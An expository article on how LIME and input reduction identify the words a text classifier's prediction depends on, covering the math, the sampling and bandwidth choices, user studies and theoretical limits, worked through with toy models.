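# LIME and input reduction for text models: how they pick out the relevant words, and how far their explanations can be trusted

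## Explaining a text model's prediction after the fact

LIME and input reduction are procedures for finding the words in a text that a machine-learning model's prediction depends on. Both remove words from the text, run the model again on what remains and record how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain single predictions of any classifier. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction for a different purpose, to expose odd behaviour in models and weaknesses in the existing ways of explaining them. Input reduction produces a short list of words on which the model still makes its original prediction, and later authors have often cited such lists as explanations.

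An example in the LIME paper shows why it is useful to know which words influenced a prediction. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" correctly classified 94% of the test posts. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to one of its predictions, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

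### What a text classifier takes in and puts out

A text classifier, such as a spam filter or a program that identifies a document's language, assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. In sentiment analysis, the standard teaching example, the text is a review and the labels are "positive" and "negative". The classifier receives the text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A probabilistic classifier, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the term in *Speech and Language Processing*, also returns a probability for every label, and its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Below, f(y | x) is the probability that the model f assigns to label y for the text x.

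*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates this with invented model outputs for real film reviews. The correct label gets a probability of 0.91 for "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" (positive), but only 0.18 for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" (negative). The second prediction is a mistake, and a method that could explain only correct predictions would be of limited use.

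Some classifiers are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. In logistic regression, each feature of the text has a weight. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a short, mixed film review and six features. Two of the features count the words that appear on a list of positive words, with weight 2.5, and on a list of negative words, with weight −5. The review contains three positive and two negative words, the full sum is 0.833, and the probability of "positive" is 0.70. A reader can redo the calculation by hand and see how much each feature contributed.

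A neural network is harder to interpret because it turns words into long lists of numbers and combines those lists through many layers, and few of the intermediate numbers correspond to anything a person could name. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two senses of "black box", a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. For LIME, a more practical definition that covers both is a model that an investigator can query for outputs but whose internal workings the investigator does not consult. An outsider has to treat a company's secret model this way. A researcher who has all of a network's weights may still choose to do so, because the same procedure then works on any classifier and allows comparisons between different types of models.

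A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate procedure after a model has made its prediction. Logistic regression doesn't need one, because its calculation already shows how it reached the prediction. Rudin prefers readable models like this when the stakes are high, and she points out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Her evidence that readable models lose little accuracy comes mainly from structured data, such as tables of ages and past convictions, and she grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Raw text is more like images than tables in this respect. Madsen and colleagues reply that readable models tend to be specific to one task and hard to build, so industry rarely builds them, whereas a post-hoc method can be applied to a finished model without affecting its performance.

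Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that even when a model is designed to be readable, "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many neural networks that computes how strongly each token feeds into the next step. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that reading.

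### Scores for every word, or a short list of words

An explanation of a text model's prediction can either score each word or identify a set of relevant words without scoring them. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) makes the same distinction for features in general. LIME gives each word a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction. In the opening example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation gives "sneeze" and "headache" weight in favour of the diagnosis and "no fatigue" weight against it. Input reduction produces a set, made up of the words that remain when deleting any more would change the prediction.

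Scores rank the words and can mark some of them as evidence for another label. But a score of 0.4 means little unless the reader knows what comparison produced it, and different methods make different comparisons. A set of words is easier to interpret, and anyone can check it by running the model on those words alone. If the prediction stays the same when all the other words are deleted, the set is called a sufficient subset. The set doesn't show whether a different one would have worked equally well.

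### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest attribution comes from deleting a single word and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. For word i of a text x, the leave-one-out score is

f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where y is the label that the model predicts for the full text. A positive score means that the model was more confident with the word than without it, and a negative score means the reverse. The method costs one query per word on top of the query for the full text, so a review of 200 words takes 201 runs of the model.

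Feng and colleagues, whose formula this is, found deleting each word in turn too slow for their purposes. They instead estimated the scores from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the numbers representing a word change. A single forward and backward pass through the network then covers every word. They report that the estimate picked the same words for removal as exhaustive deletion did. However, computing the gradient requires access to the inside of the model, so their experiments did not treat the models as black boxes, although the definition of the score would have allowed it.

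The leave-one-out method is credited to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016). Their paper, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used it to score words for three recurrent networks, then the standard architecture for text, trained on sentences from film reviews. The results looked sensible. The highest-scoring words for the most accurate network were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Negative scores were also informative. Deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" moved the network towards the right answer, strongly positive, because it had been treating an affectionate insult as a real one.

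Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-probability of the *correct* label, so their negative scores point to words that lead the model into error. The formula above uses the *predicted* label, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one and applies to wrong predictions in the same way as to right ones.

### Two models and a three-word review

A made-up example shows what leave-one-out can miss. Two models are given the review "funny moving film", and each outputs 1 for positive or 0 for not positive. Model EITHER outputs 1 if at least one of the words "funny" and "moving" is present. Model BOTH outputs 1 only if both are present. Neither model uses "film".

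| Text given to the model | EITHER | BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| funny moving film | 1 | 1 |
| moving film | 1 | 0 |
| funny film | 1 | 0 |
| funny moving | 1 | 1 |
| film | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives the output for the full review, and the next three rows give the outputs after one deletion. Subtracting them from the first row yields the leave-one-out scores:

| Model | funny | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|
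| EITHER | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BOTH | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For BOTH, the scores pick out the right words, but they can't be read as shares of the output, because they add up to 2 and the output can fall by at most 1. For EITHER, the scores don't pick out the right words. Deleting only "funny" or only "moving" changes nothing, because the other word is enough to keep the output at 1. Both words therefore score 0, the same as "film", which never affects this model. A model that ignored its input and always output 1 would also produce three zeros. Only the last row of the first table, where "funny" and "moving" are both missing, distinguishes EITHER from such a model, and leave-one-out never deletes both.

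Before LIME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) showed in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that hiding one value at a time can make relevant values look irrelevant. For example, "1 OR 1" is still true if only one of the 1s is hidden, so such a method would call both irrelevant. They proposed comparing outputs across all subsets of the values instead. If each hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being true when both are hidden. Revealing either 1 makes it certain, and the method splits the gain of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each. The number of subsets doubles with every additional word and passes a million at 20 words, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the result from a sample. LIME also samples texts with several words missing, but it uses the outputs differently.

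Gradient scores can miss relevant inputs, just as removing inputs one at a time can. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, both set to 1, whose output is already at its maximum. Setting either input to 0 does not change the output, and the gradient for each input is also zero. This is usually called saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of scoring methods, still lists it among the failures of gradient scores.

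A smooth model can behave much like EITHER, which jumps between 0 and 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's logistic regression, deleting "great" from their sample review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.16, a leave-one-out score of 0.54. If the review had contained three more words from the positive list, the probability would have started at 0.9998, and deleting "great" would have lowered it by less than 0.003. The word's weight in the model is 2.5 in both cases, but its score almost vanishes in the second because the other positive words are enough for the prediction. The same is likely in any review that makes its point more than once.

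Redundancy causes a different problem for methods that return a set of words. For EITHER, "funny" alone preserves the prediction, and so does "moving" alone. A procedure that looks for a small sufficient subset will return one and drop the other. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports this behaviour for images that contained two patches, either of which was enough for the model's full output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the output, selected only one patch. Returning one word is better than returning three zeros, but someone who sees only "funny" cannot tell that "moving" would also have preserved the prediction. For BOTH, the smallest sufficient subset is the pair, so neither word is dropped.

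### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers distinguish between the faithfulness and plausibility of an explanation, because an explanation can misrepresent the model and still convince readers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the prediction, while plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes a sentence justifying each of a classifier's predictions. These sentences will sound right because the generator learned from convincing examples, but nothing in its training connects them to what the classifier computed.

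Suppose such a generator wrote that the review "funny moving film" is positive because it calls the film both funny and moving. Most people would accept that. The explanation is correct for BOTH but wrong for EITHER, which needs only one of those words, and since the two models give the same output on this review, it would sound equally good for each model. By contrast, the leave-one-out scores for EITHER are accurate but look absurd as an explanation. All three are zero because removing any one word leaves the output unchanged, and the error begins only when someone concludes from them that no word contributed.

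## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME replaces the black-box model, for one text at a time, with a model simple enough to read. It makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the words to the outputs. This sum is the surrogate model, and the words with the largest weights are the explanation. Unlike leave-one-out, LIME usually deletes several words at once.

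### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a text x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where "argmin" means the choice of g that makes the expression after it as small as possible. The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the black-box model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one chosen label, and LIME explains each label separately.
- G is the family of readable models that LIME considers, and g is one member of it.
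- π_x(z) is the closeness of an altered copy z to the original x. It is near 1 for close copies and near 0 for distant ones.
- L(f, g, π_x) measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f on the copies, with close copies counting most. A small L means high local fidelity.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of words with a non-zero weight.

The definition would allow decision trees or lists of rules as surrogates. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, which have the form

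g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

Here d is the number of distinct words in the original, and z′ is a list of d ones and zeros that records which of them are still present in the copy z. Each word has one weight, and w₀ is the surrogate's output when every word is gone. (The formula in the 2016 paper has no w₀, but the released program fits one.) The error term adds up the squared differences over all copies:

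L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The black box receives the words and may process them in any way, while the surrogate receives only ones and zeros that mark which words are present. LIME can therefore use words to explain a network that works on long lists of numbers.

LIME's general definition allows a simpler surrogate to make up for a worse fit, but the text version does not. It sets Ω(g) to zero if g uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, so LIME looks for the best-fitting sum with no more than K words.

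### Making and labelling the copies

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the released program does this. For the text "good cast, good script, dull film", LIME lists the distinct words "good", "cast", "script", "dull" and "film", so d is 5. For each copy, it draws a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely, then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. If s is 2 and the words picked are "good" and "film", the copy reads "cast, script, dull" and z′ is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0).

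The black box then processes the copy like any other text. If it returns a probability of 0.35 for "positive", the surrogate should output 0.35 for (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). Because the surrogate learns only to imitate the black box, the procedure uses no human labels.

According to its documentation, the LIME package generates 5,000 samples by default and reports up to 10 words. For a 200-word review, that means about 25 times as many queries as leave-one-out needs. Ribeiro and colleagues report that with 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

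Because every value of s is equally likely, the average copy has lost about half of its words. In a review with 100 distinct words, roughly 50 of the 5,000 copies lack exactly one word, so the expected number of copies that lack only "masterpiece" is one half. About 2,500 copies lack "masterpiece" along with other words, so LIME's evidence about a word comes almost entirely from texts that have lost many other words too.

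### How local the explanation is

The copies do not all count equally in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues define the closeness of a copy as

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the bandwidth. For text they use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The original is a list of d ones, and a copy with s deletions has d − s ones. The cosine is then (d − s) / (√d · √(d − s)), which simplifies to √(1 − s/d), and the distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d).

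This distance depends only on the share of missing words. A copy of a film review without "masterpiece" is as close to the original as a copy without "the", although the first may read very differently.

The released program departs from the 2016 formula in two details that matter for reading its settings. It multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to 0.25 in the units used by Mardaoui and Garreau. It also divides by 2σ² where the original formula divides by σ². The following weights come from the program's version of the formula:

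| Share of words missing | Distance | Weight at bandwidth 0.25 (default) | Weight at bandwidth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With the 2016 formula and the same value of 0.25, a copy missing 20% of its words would have a weight of about 0.84, one missing 50% about 0.25, and one missing 90% less than 0.001.

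At the default setting, LIME's explanations are therefore only loosely local. A copy that has lost half of the review still gets half the weight of an almost intact one. If we add up the weights over all values of s for a long text, copies missing more than a fifth of their words carry about 61% of the total weight, and those missing more than half carry about 18%. The weight LIME gives a word thus reflects the effect of large changes to the text as well as small ones.

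The bandwidth can also change the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document for a range of bandwidths. It was negative near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so "came" counted against the prediction at one setting and in favour of it at another. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The developers of eli5, a separate implementation of LIME, warn that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Two people may report different LIME weights for the same model and text merely because they used different settings.

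### Fitting the surrogate

Finding the best weighted sum of at most K words would mean comparing a huge number of word sets, so LIME uses an approximation that Ribeiro and colleagues call K-LASSO. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights, and a strong penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero. K-LASSO tracks how the weights change as the penalty varies and uses this to pick K words. It then drops the penalty and refits the weights of those words by ordinary least squares, the standard way to minimise squared errors.

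The released program offers Lasso as an option, but by default it uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero, so the program has to select the words in a separate step. If the user asks for six words or fewer, it selects them one at a time. If the user asks for more (the default is 10), it fits all the words together and keeps those with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.

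The ridge penalty makes little difference. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the error term grows with the number of copies, 5,000 by default, while the penalty grows with the number of distinct words, often a few dozen. They therefore set it to zero in their analysis. They also leave out the step that selects words, so their results describe the full set of weights, not the shortened list that a user sees.

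*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives an example of a LIME explanation. A neural network classified the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23 and gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which together with w₀ came to 1.04. This sum can exceed 1 because a linear model's output isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1, even when the model approximates a probability. A reader would conclude from this explanation that "sucks" counted against a positive classification but "funny" and "moment" outweighed it.

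### What a sum of words cannot represent

Ribeiro and colleagues concede two limits of this design. The first is that the ones and zeros may be too crude to represent what the model does. Their example is an image classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches, and no pattern of hidden patches can represent a colour tone across the whole picture.

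Word order creates the same difficulty for text. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so both have the same list of ones, even if a model treats them differently. Repeated words create it too, because "good" in the earlier example has one weight for both appearances. By default, the LIME package deletes all occurrences of a word together, but it has a setting that treats each occurrence as a separate feature and replaces deleted words with a placeholder. Its documentation recommends this setting for classifiers that use word order, which includes most neural networks.

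LIME is also limited because the model may be strongly non-linear even close to the text. Model BOTH from the previous section outputs 1 only when "funny" and "moving" are both present. A linear surrogate would need w₀ = 0 to match the output when both are absent, and a weight of 0 for each word to match the outputs when only one is present. It would then also output 0 for the full review, where BOTH outputs 1. More samples cannot remove this error, because no choice of weights fits all four cases.

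A user can at least check for such failures. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the result with the explanation. The released program returns this measure as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A low value means the weights describe the black box badly even on the copies LIME used to compute them.

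### Spotting a classifier that fails on new data

In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues' main argument for LIME is that it helps find bad models. One was the newsgroups classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same fault. In an earlier user study on this dataset, people had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes without noticing any problem with the data.

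One explanation covers only one prediction, and nobody has time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure, SP-LIME, that selects a few texts whose explanations together cover the words that matter most across the dataset. It computes the importance of word j as

I_j = √(Σ |W_ij|)

where W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of text i and the sum runs over all texts. It then repeatedly adds the text whose explanation contributes the most importance from words not yet covered. This simple method is certain to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

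Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use such explanations by comparing the original newsgroups classifier with a version trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. They also collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test both classifiers on new material.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
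|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier had the higher test accuracy but did little better than chance on the web pages. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning saw six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were either drawn at random or selected by SP-LIME, and 100 people took part in each of the four conditions. People in all four conditions usually identified the better classifier, and they did best with LIME explanations of documents selected by SP-LIME.

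Since the greedy method also worked well, part of the benefit came from seeing influential words at all, not from how LIME finds them. No group made the choice without explanations. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, because anyone who knows what atheism and Christianity are can see that the word "Host" is a poor reason to choose between them.

In a further experiment, crowd workers improved the original classifier. Ten people each looked at explanations for ten documents and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Each path through the three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although none of the workers knew those pages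 existed. It improved less with randomly drawn documents than with selected ones. With selected documents, a path removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the users had chosen 174 of them.

In the paper's best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but some of it may come from having a second look, because the same students answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group.

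### Judging models without an obvious fault

Later studies used models with less obvious faults, and LIME helped people much less. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine explanation methods, including random word selection, on neural networks that classified Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. The participants were 367 crowd workers for the reviews and 121 students and graduates for the abstracts. They scored 1 for a confident correct answer, 0.5 for an unsure correct answer, and −1 or −0.5 for confident or unsure wrong answers.

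One of their tasks resembled the choice between the two newsgroups classifiers. Participants saw two copies of the same text. One copy highlighted the words that mattered most to a well-trained network, and the other highlighted the words that mattered most to a worse network. Participants then chose the more reasonable model. When LIME selected the words, the average score was −0.02 for reviews and 0.03 for abstracts, about what guessing would give. On the reviews, no method clearly did better than highlighting random words.

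The difference from the 2016 result probably comes from the task. The worse network for reviews had stopped training early, and the one for abstracts had learned from a narrower range of topics, so nothing in their training would have favored words as odd as "Host". Participants also judged one text at a time, with at most three highlighted words per network, while those in the 2016 study saw six documents chosen for their coverage. LIME can expose a model that uses the wrong kind of word, but a model that is only somewhat worse may use words that look as sensible as the better model's.

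In another task, LIME had the highest average score of all nine methods. Participants saw only the three most important words and guessed the document's class, and they scored when they named the class the network had predicted. LIME scored 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. When the network's prediction was wrong, LIME still scored 0.64 on both datasets. A reader can thus infer the model's prediction from LIME's words, but those words also make a mistaken prediction look well supported.

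That is a drawback when people have to decide whether to accept an uncertain prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants the predicted class, its probability and the words for and against it, but not the text, and asked them for the true class. LIME scored 0.02 on reviews and −0.02 on abstracts, no better than random words. One review complained that a kitchen utensil's handles "didn't fit comfortably" and that the utensil was "not what I wanted". LIME listed "comfortably" and "wanted" among the words in favour of "positive", and both look like praise out of context.

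### Predicting what a model will do

A stricter test is whether people who have seen explanations can predict the model's output on other texts. Hase and Bansal ran such a test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. In the other version, they saw an input and its prediction and guessed what the model would do after some words or values had changed, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal balanced correct and incorrect predictions so that students could not succeed by always giving the true answer.

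On sentences from film reviews, the students' average accuracy before explanations was about 63%. LIME raised it by 0.99 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 9.58. The experiment found no evidence of a benefit, but with 190 responses it could not rule out a gain of ten points. On tables of personal data, where the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.25 points. The difference may be because every row of a table has the same columns, so what a student learns about age or education also applies to the next person, whereas two film reviews may share hardly any informative words.

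One example shows how an explanation can fail to help a reader predict what the model will do with a new text. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME's surrogate for the original had a w₀ of 0.91 and five words with weights below 0.04 in absolute value, so nothing in it suggested that the prediction was fragile. Three of those five words were among the ones that changed. But LIME only deletes words, so the surrogate has no weights for the new words in the altered sentence, such as "devoid".

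The students nevertheless liked LIME. They gave its explanations for text an average of 4.78 out of 7 for showing why the system "thought what it did", the highest rating of the five methods tested. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. *LIMEtree* (2020) reports a similar mismatch from a small pilot study with images. All participants found LIME explanations easy or very easy to use, but they performed worse with them than with a rival method that the researchers had developed themselves.

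People may need to experiment with a model before an explanation becomes useful. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) had 173 crowd workers do this. The model's task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right only about 60% of the time, while BERT, a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text, reached 89.8% after further training on such reviews. Participants guessed the model's output for a review, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience the review described. They saw the effect of each edit immediately. Most groups also saw highlighted words during the 20 training reviews, but no group saw them in the 10 test reviews that followed.

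The table gives the results for BERT. "Integrated gradients" scores words by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the text. The "linear student" is a simple model that gives each word a weight. Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews.

| What participants saw in training | Correct guesses of the output | Test predictions flipped | Average fall in confidence in the test |
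|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from the linear student | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and a list of its 40 strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The LIME group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants did use the highlights. When their first edit was a substitution, they chose a word from the top fifth of LIME's highlights 67% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered the model's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear student.

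Arora and colleagues also ran the guessing experiment with a logistic regression model and showed participants its actual weights, which describe exactly how it works. Participants guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without them, a difference that was not significant. If a correct explanation of a simple model does not help people guess its output, their failure to guess BERT's output with LIME is weak evidence against LIME. The editing results are more informative because some explanations of BERT did help there.

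The most successful group had a list of 40 words that described BERT's behaviour across thousands of hotel reviews. LIME fits a new surrogate model for every text, so its users had to work out which words would matter in the next review.

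## What LIME's weights measure

A LIME weight is a coefficient in a regression on copies of one text with words removed at random. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the number of copies grows, the weights approach fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the bandwidth. The weights that a user sees after 5,000 copies are estimates of those values, with some random error.

The fixed values are linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME weights are the sums of their LIME weights. This is useful because many models are sums of simpler ones. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its explanation is the average of the explanations LIME would give for the individual trees.

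### A difference between averages

The exact formula for these values is long, but it becomes readable if the text has many distinct words and the bandwidth is so wide that every copy counts equally. The weight of a word is then approximately

3 × (average output on copies that contain the word − typical average for the words of the text)

The second term takes the same kind of average for each word in the text and then averages the results.

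The factor of 3 makes up for a side effect of the sampling. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "funny" is present and 0 otherwise. On copies that contain "funny", the average output is 1. A copy that contains some other word, such as "plot", has probably lost fewer words than most copies, so it has about a 2/3 chance of also containing "funny". The average output is therefore about 2/3 on copies with "plot", as it is for nearly every other word. "Funny" gets a weight of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and "plot" gets 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0, as they should.

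Leave-one-out compares the model's output on the full text with its output on the text minus one word. LIME with a wide bandwidth compares average outputs over copies of the text with about half of the words removed. A word gets a high weight if the output tends to be higher on the copies that keep it, whatever else is missing.

### Models for which the weights come out right

Mardaoui and Garreau tested the theory on models simple enough that they knew the right answer in advance. One was a linear model on TF-IDF values, a standard way to represent a document as numbers. TF, the term frequency, is how often a word appears in the document. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is ln((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of documents in a collection and N_j is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word that appears in all of them has an IDF of 1, and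 a word that appears in 99 has an IDF of 3.30. The TF-IDF value is TF times IDF, scaled so that the squares of a document's values add up to 1.

In a linear model, a word's contribution is its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. LIME's weight for the word is about 1.36 times that contribution. The extra 0.36 comes from deleting other words, which shrinks the constant that TF-IDF values are divided by and so raises the values of the words that remain. In copies that contain a given word, its value averages about 1.22 times the original. In copies that contain some other word, the given word is present about two-thirds of the time, with a value about 1.15 times the original. The formula above gives 3 × (1.22 − 2/3 × 1.15) = 1.36.

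The factor is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly. The derivation assumes a very wide bandwidth and a text that no single word dominates, but its predictions also matched 100 runs at the default settings on a review with 29 distinct words. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the predicted weights were too large.

The other test used rules about which words are present. If a rule outputs 1 only when p given words are all present, then in theory each of those words gets a weight of about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)) in a long text with a wide bandwidth, and all other words get about 0. The weight is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two and 0.3 for each of three. Mardaoui and Garreau tried a rule that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Adding up the parts of this rule gives "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two words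 about 0.2 each. At the default bandwidth the exact numbers differ, but in 100 runs LIME again gave high weights to the three words, with "food" highest, and almost nothing to the rest.

By the same formula, a word can get a low weight even when the model's output depends on it. If a model outputs 1 only when ten particular words are all present, each gets a weight of only about 0.045, although deleting any one of them from the full text would change the output to 0. Most copies are already missing at least one of the other nine words, so removing the tenth rarely changes the output.

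These results support LIME, but only for models that a person could understand without it. Mardaoui and Garreau study linear models and simple rules, and leave other models, including neural networks, to future work. Their analysis omits word selection, so it does not show that the released program would list the right ten words. They also could not prove that LIME always gives a weight of zero to a word the model ignores.

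### EITHER and BOTH under LIME

The two models for the three-word review "funny moving film" show what a single weight per word leaves out. EITHER outputs 1 if "funny" or "moving" is present, BOTH outputs 1 only if both are, and neither uses "film". The review has only eight possible copies, from the full text to an empty one, so we can calculate the surrogate exactly, though the result depends on which copies we use to fit it.

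| Copies that count | EITHER: funny, moving, film | BOTH: funny, moving, film | Intercept w₀: EITHER, BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| Only the full review and single deletions | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| LIME's own sampling, very wide bandwidth | 0.67, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.17 | 0.06, −0.06 |
| LIME's own sampling, default bandwidth | 0.41, 0.41, 0.18 | 0.59, 0.59, −0.18 | 0.33, −0.33 |

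If all eight copies count equally, the two models get identical weights. Deleting "funny" changes the output of EITHER only when "moving" is missing, and the output of BOTH only when "moving" is present. "Moving" is missing from exactly half of the copies, so in each model deleting "funny" changes the output half the time, and the word gets a weight of 0.5. Only the intercepts differ, and a list of words and weights does not include them. R² doesn't distinguish the models either, since it is 0.67 for both surrogates.

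If only the full review and the three single deletions count, the surrogate fits the outputs perfectly and its weights equal the leave-one-out scores.

The last two rows follow from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for LIME's actual sampling, which first draws the number of words to delete. In a three-word text, this makes the empty copy three times as common as any other. "Film" then gets a weight although neither model uses it, so the property that Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove is false for very short texts. This happens because, as described above, a copy that still has "film" has probably kept other words too, and a straight-line fit assigns part of their effect to "film". The effect almost disappears in longer texts. For a long review in which the models depend only on "funny" and "moving", a very wide bandwidth gives each of these words a weight of 0.50 in both models, as in the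 first row. The default bandwidth gives about 0.63 for BOTH and 0.37 for EITHER.

Even at the default setting, LIME's weights cannot show whether either word is enough on its own, both are needed, or each contributes separately. A third model that added 0.63 for each of the two words would get the same weights as BOTH, but it would respond quite differently to losing one of them. LIME does improve on leave-one-out for EITHER, because at the default setting it gives the model's two words clearly positive weights, while leave-one-out gives three zeros.

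The bandwidth even changes which model appears to rely more on "funny". EITHER has the higher weight in the third row, and BOTH does in the fourth. The bandwidth also matters in a real review, where it changed the sign of the weight for "came". With a narrow bandwidth, the weight measures the word's effect in a nearly complete text, while with a wide one it measures the effect among fragments. The model may respond to the word in opposite ways in these two situations, so both signs could be correct.

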